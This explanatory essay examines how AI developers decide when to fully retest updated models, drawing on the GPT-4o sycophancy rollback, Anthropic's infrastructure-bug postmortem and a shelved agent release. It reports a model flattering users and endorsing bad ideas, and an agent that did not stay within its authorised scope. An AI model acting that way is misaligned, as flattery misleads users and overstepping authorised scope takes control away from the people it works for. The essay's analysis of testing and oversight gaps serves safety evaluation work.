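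Popular products can supply enough data to detect tiny changes. If 90% of rated answers receive a thumbs-up, detecting a rise to 90.2% takes about 350,000 ratings per version, or more if some users rate several answers. Detecting changes in rare harms takes more data. If a serious problem occurs in 1 in 100,000 conversations, detecting a doubling of that rate takes about 2.4 million conversations per version, and the developer also needs a way to recognise the problem.

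In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, encouraged their anger and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began a full rollback within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) explains that automated evaluations had looked good and users in A/B tests had seemed to like the update. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results.

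The A/B test against the previous version missed the sycophancy because it measured users' approval, and users may rate flattering answers higher. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process. Testing more users would only have measured their approval more precisely. One of the changes had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, so the test probably favored the same quality that training had encouraged.

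OpenAI promised to add evaluations for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the numerical results were good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some volunteers try certain updates before release. These changes addressed the sycophancy failure, but a sycophancy evaluation cannot catch a different problem that nobody has thought to measure. Hands-on testing might catch such a problem, but this will prevent a bad release only if managers are willing to delay the launch because of what testers find.

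In August and early September 2025, some users received worse answers from Claude although Anthropic had not intended to change the models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) traced this to three overlapping infrastructure bugs. The first began on 5 August and at first sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. The other two bugs disrupted how the system chose each token and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

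Anthropic had been running benchmarks and trying changes on small groups of users first, but its evaluations did not show the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. The bugs also affected different hardware at different rates, so the reports seemed inconsistent.

A routing fault that affects few requests is hard to detect from the overall success rate. Suppose misrouted requests succeed 60% of the time instead of 70%. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall rate falls by only 0.08 percentage points, and detecting that drop takes about five million tasks per version when each version is tested on a different set of tasks. If 16% are misrouted, the rate falls by 1.6 points, and about 13,000 tasks per version are enough. Comparing results separately for each type of server would make the fault much easier to find.

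Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality checks on the systems that serve customers, and better tools for investigating complaints. It also added a test for unexpected characters. The case shows why developers need to test again when they change the software or hardware around a model, even if the weights stay the same.

In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users had authorised. OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra.

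OpenAI could have justified that decision without showing that GPT-6.1 was worse than GPT-6. An agent that leaves its authorised scope too often is unsafe to release, even if its predecessor did so just as often. Comparing versions helps find what caused a change, but an update also has to meet limits that don't depend on how the previous version performed.

Staged rollouts reduce the number of people exposed to such problems, and the company can restore the old version if the product is hosted. Staged rollouts are a poor way to find out whether a model helps with biological weapons, because one successful misuse could do irreversible harm. They also do not work for open-weight models, which a developer cannot recall once people have downloaded them.

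### Compute, time, scores and judgement as triggers

Each kind of trigger can miss changes that another would catch:

| Trigger for full testing | Main advantage | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in compute | The developer can plan for it before training | Gains from fine-tuning, tools and longer reasoning |
| Elapsed time | Nobody can dispute the date | A large jump between scheduled tests |
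| Difference in benchmark scores | It measures the new model directly | Changes hidden by noise or saturation, and behaviour that nobody tests |
| Expert judgement | It can take account of all the evidence | Gradual change, and problems that the experts have an incentive to overlook |

Raw computing power is easy to record, but effective compute has to be estimated from what a model can do. Test-set loss, Anthropic's 2023 example, gives a precise estimate because it measures how well the model predicts a large amount of text. However, it is a poor measure of skills the model acquires later.

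Estimating effective compute from benchmark scores captures those skills but reintroduces the noise in the scores. Suppose a model's score rises by 10 points for each tenfold increase in effective compute, so a fourfold increase adds about 6 points. If the standard error of that gain is 2 points, the 95% confidence interval for the increase in effective compute runs from about 1.6 times to 10 times.

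Testing at fixed time intervals lets more change build up between tests when development speeds up. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six months bring as much change as a year used to, so Anthropic would have to return to its original three-month interval to keep the amount of change between tests the same.

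The estimate is uncertain. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's interval as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. It also argues that the acceleration is much clearer when the data include unreleased models. A testing schedule tied to public releases could therefore fall behind the models a company already uses internally.

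A difference in benchmark scores is the most direct trigger for more testing of a known capability, and the developer can work out in advance how large a gain the benchmark would miss. But positive scores gave false reassurance about the GPT-4o update because none of the tests covered the behaviour that had changed. Benchmark results should therefore be able to trigger more testing, but should not be enough to cancel it.

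Experts can combine evidence that no single score captures, but they may disagree about the same evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research.

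That threshold concerns a doubling in the rate of AI progress that automation could plausibly explain. Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July, and acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Clearer definitions can improve judgement, but frequent revisions make it harder to compare verdicts from year to year.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November, Anthropic did not consider its newest model, Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain in the model's system card. The next day, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned stock market listing that the company as a whole had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

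Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. But some duties in the policy depend on the model. For example, Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a significantly redacted Risk Report covers a model that has crossed this threshold. It is unclear whether a determination based on future models triggers that duty for current models.

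On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay to allow more safety work. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company moved the start of its next model's main training from November to January and raised the standards the model must meet before training begins. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, instead describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

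Amodei also proposed a law that would require companies to assess risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally. This would address dangers that arise before public release. But before training there is no new model to compare with the old one, so the assessment has to rely on forecasts and on how well the company's safeguards would work if the forecasts were too low. The company would still have to test the finished model.

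Each trigger misses different cases, so a developer should start full testing when any one of them applies. It should measure change from the last fully tested version and set a maximum interval between full tests. It should skip a test only if it can rule out a rise large enough to matter, not just because it hasn't found one.

The developer can also check the rule by fully testing a few randomly chosen versions that it would have exempted. If half of the exempted versions have a problem that full testing would reveal, testing three has an 87.5% chance of finding at least one of these versions, though three tests are too few to measure the error rate precisely.
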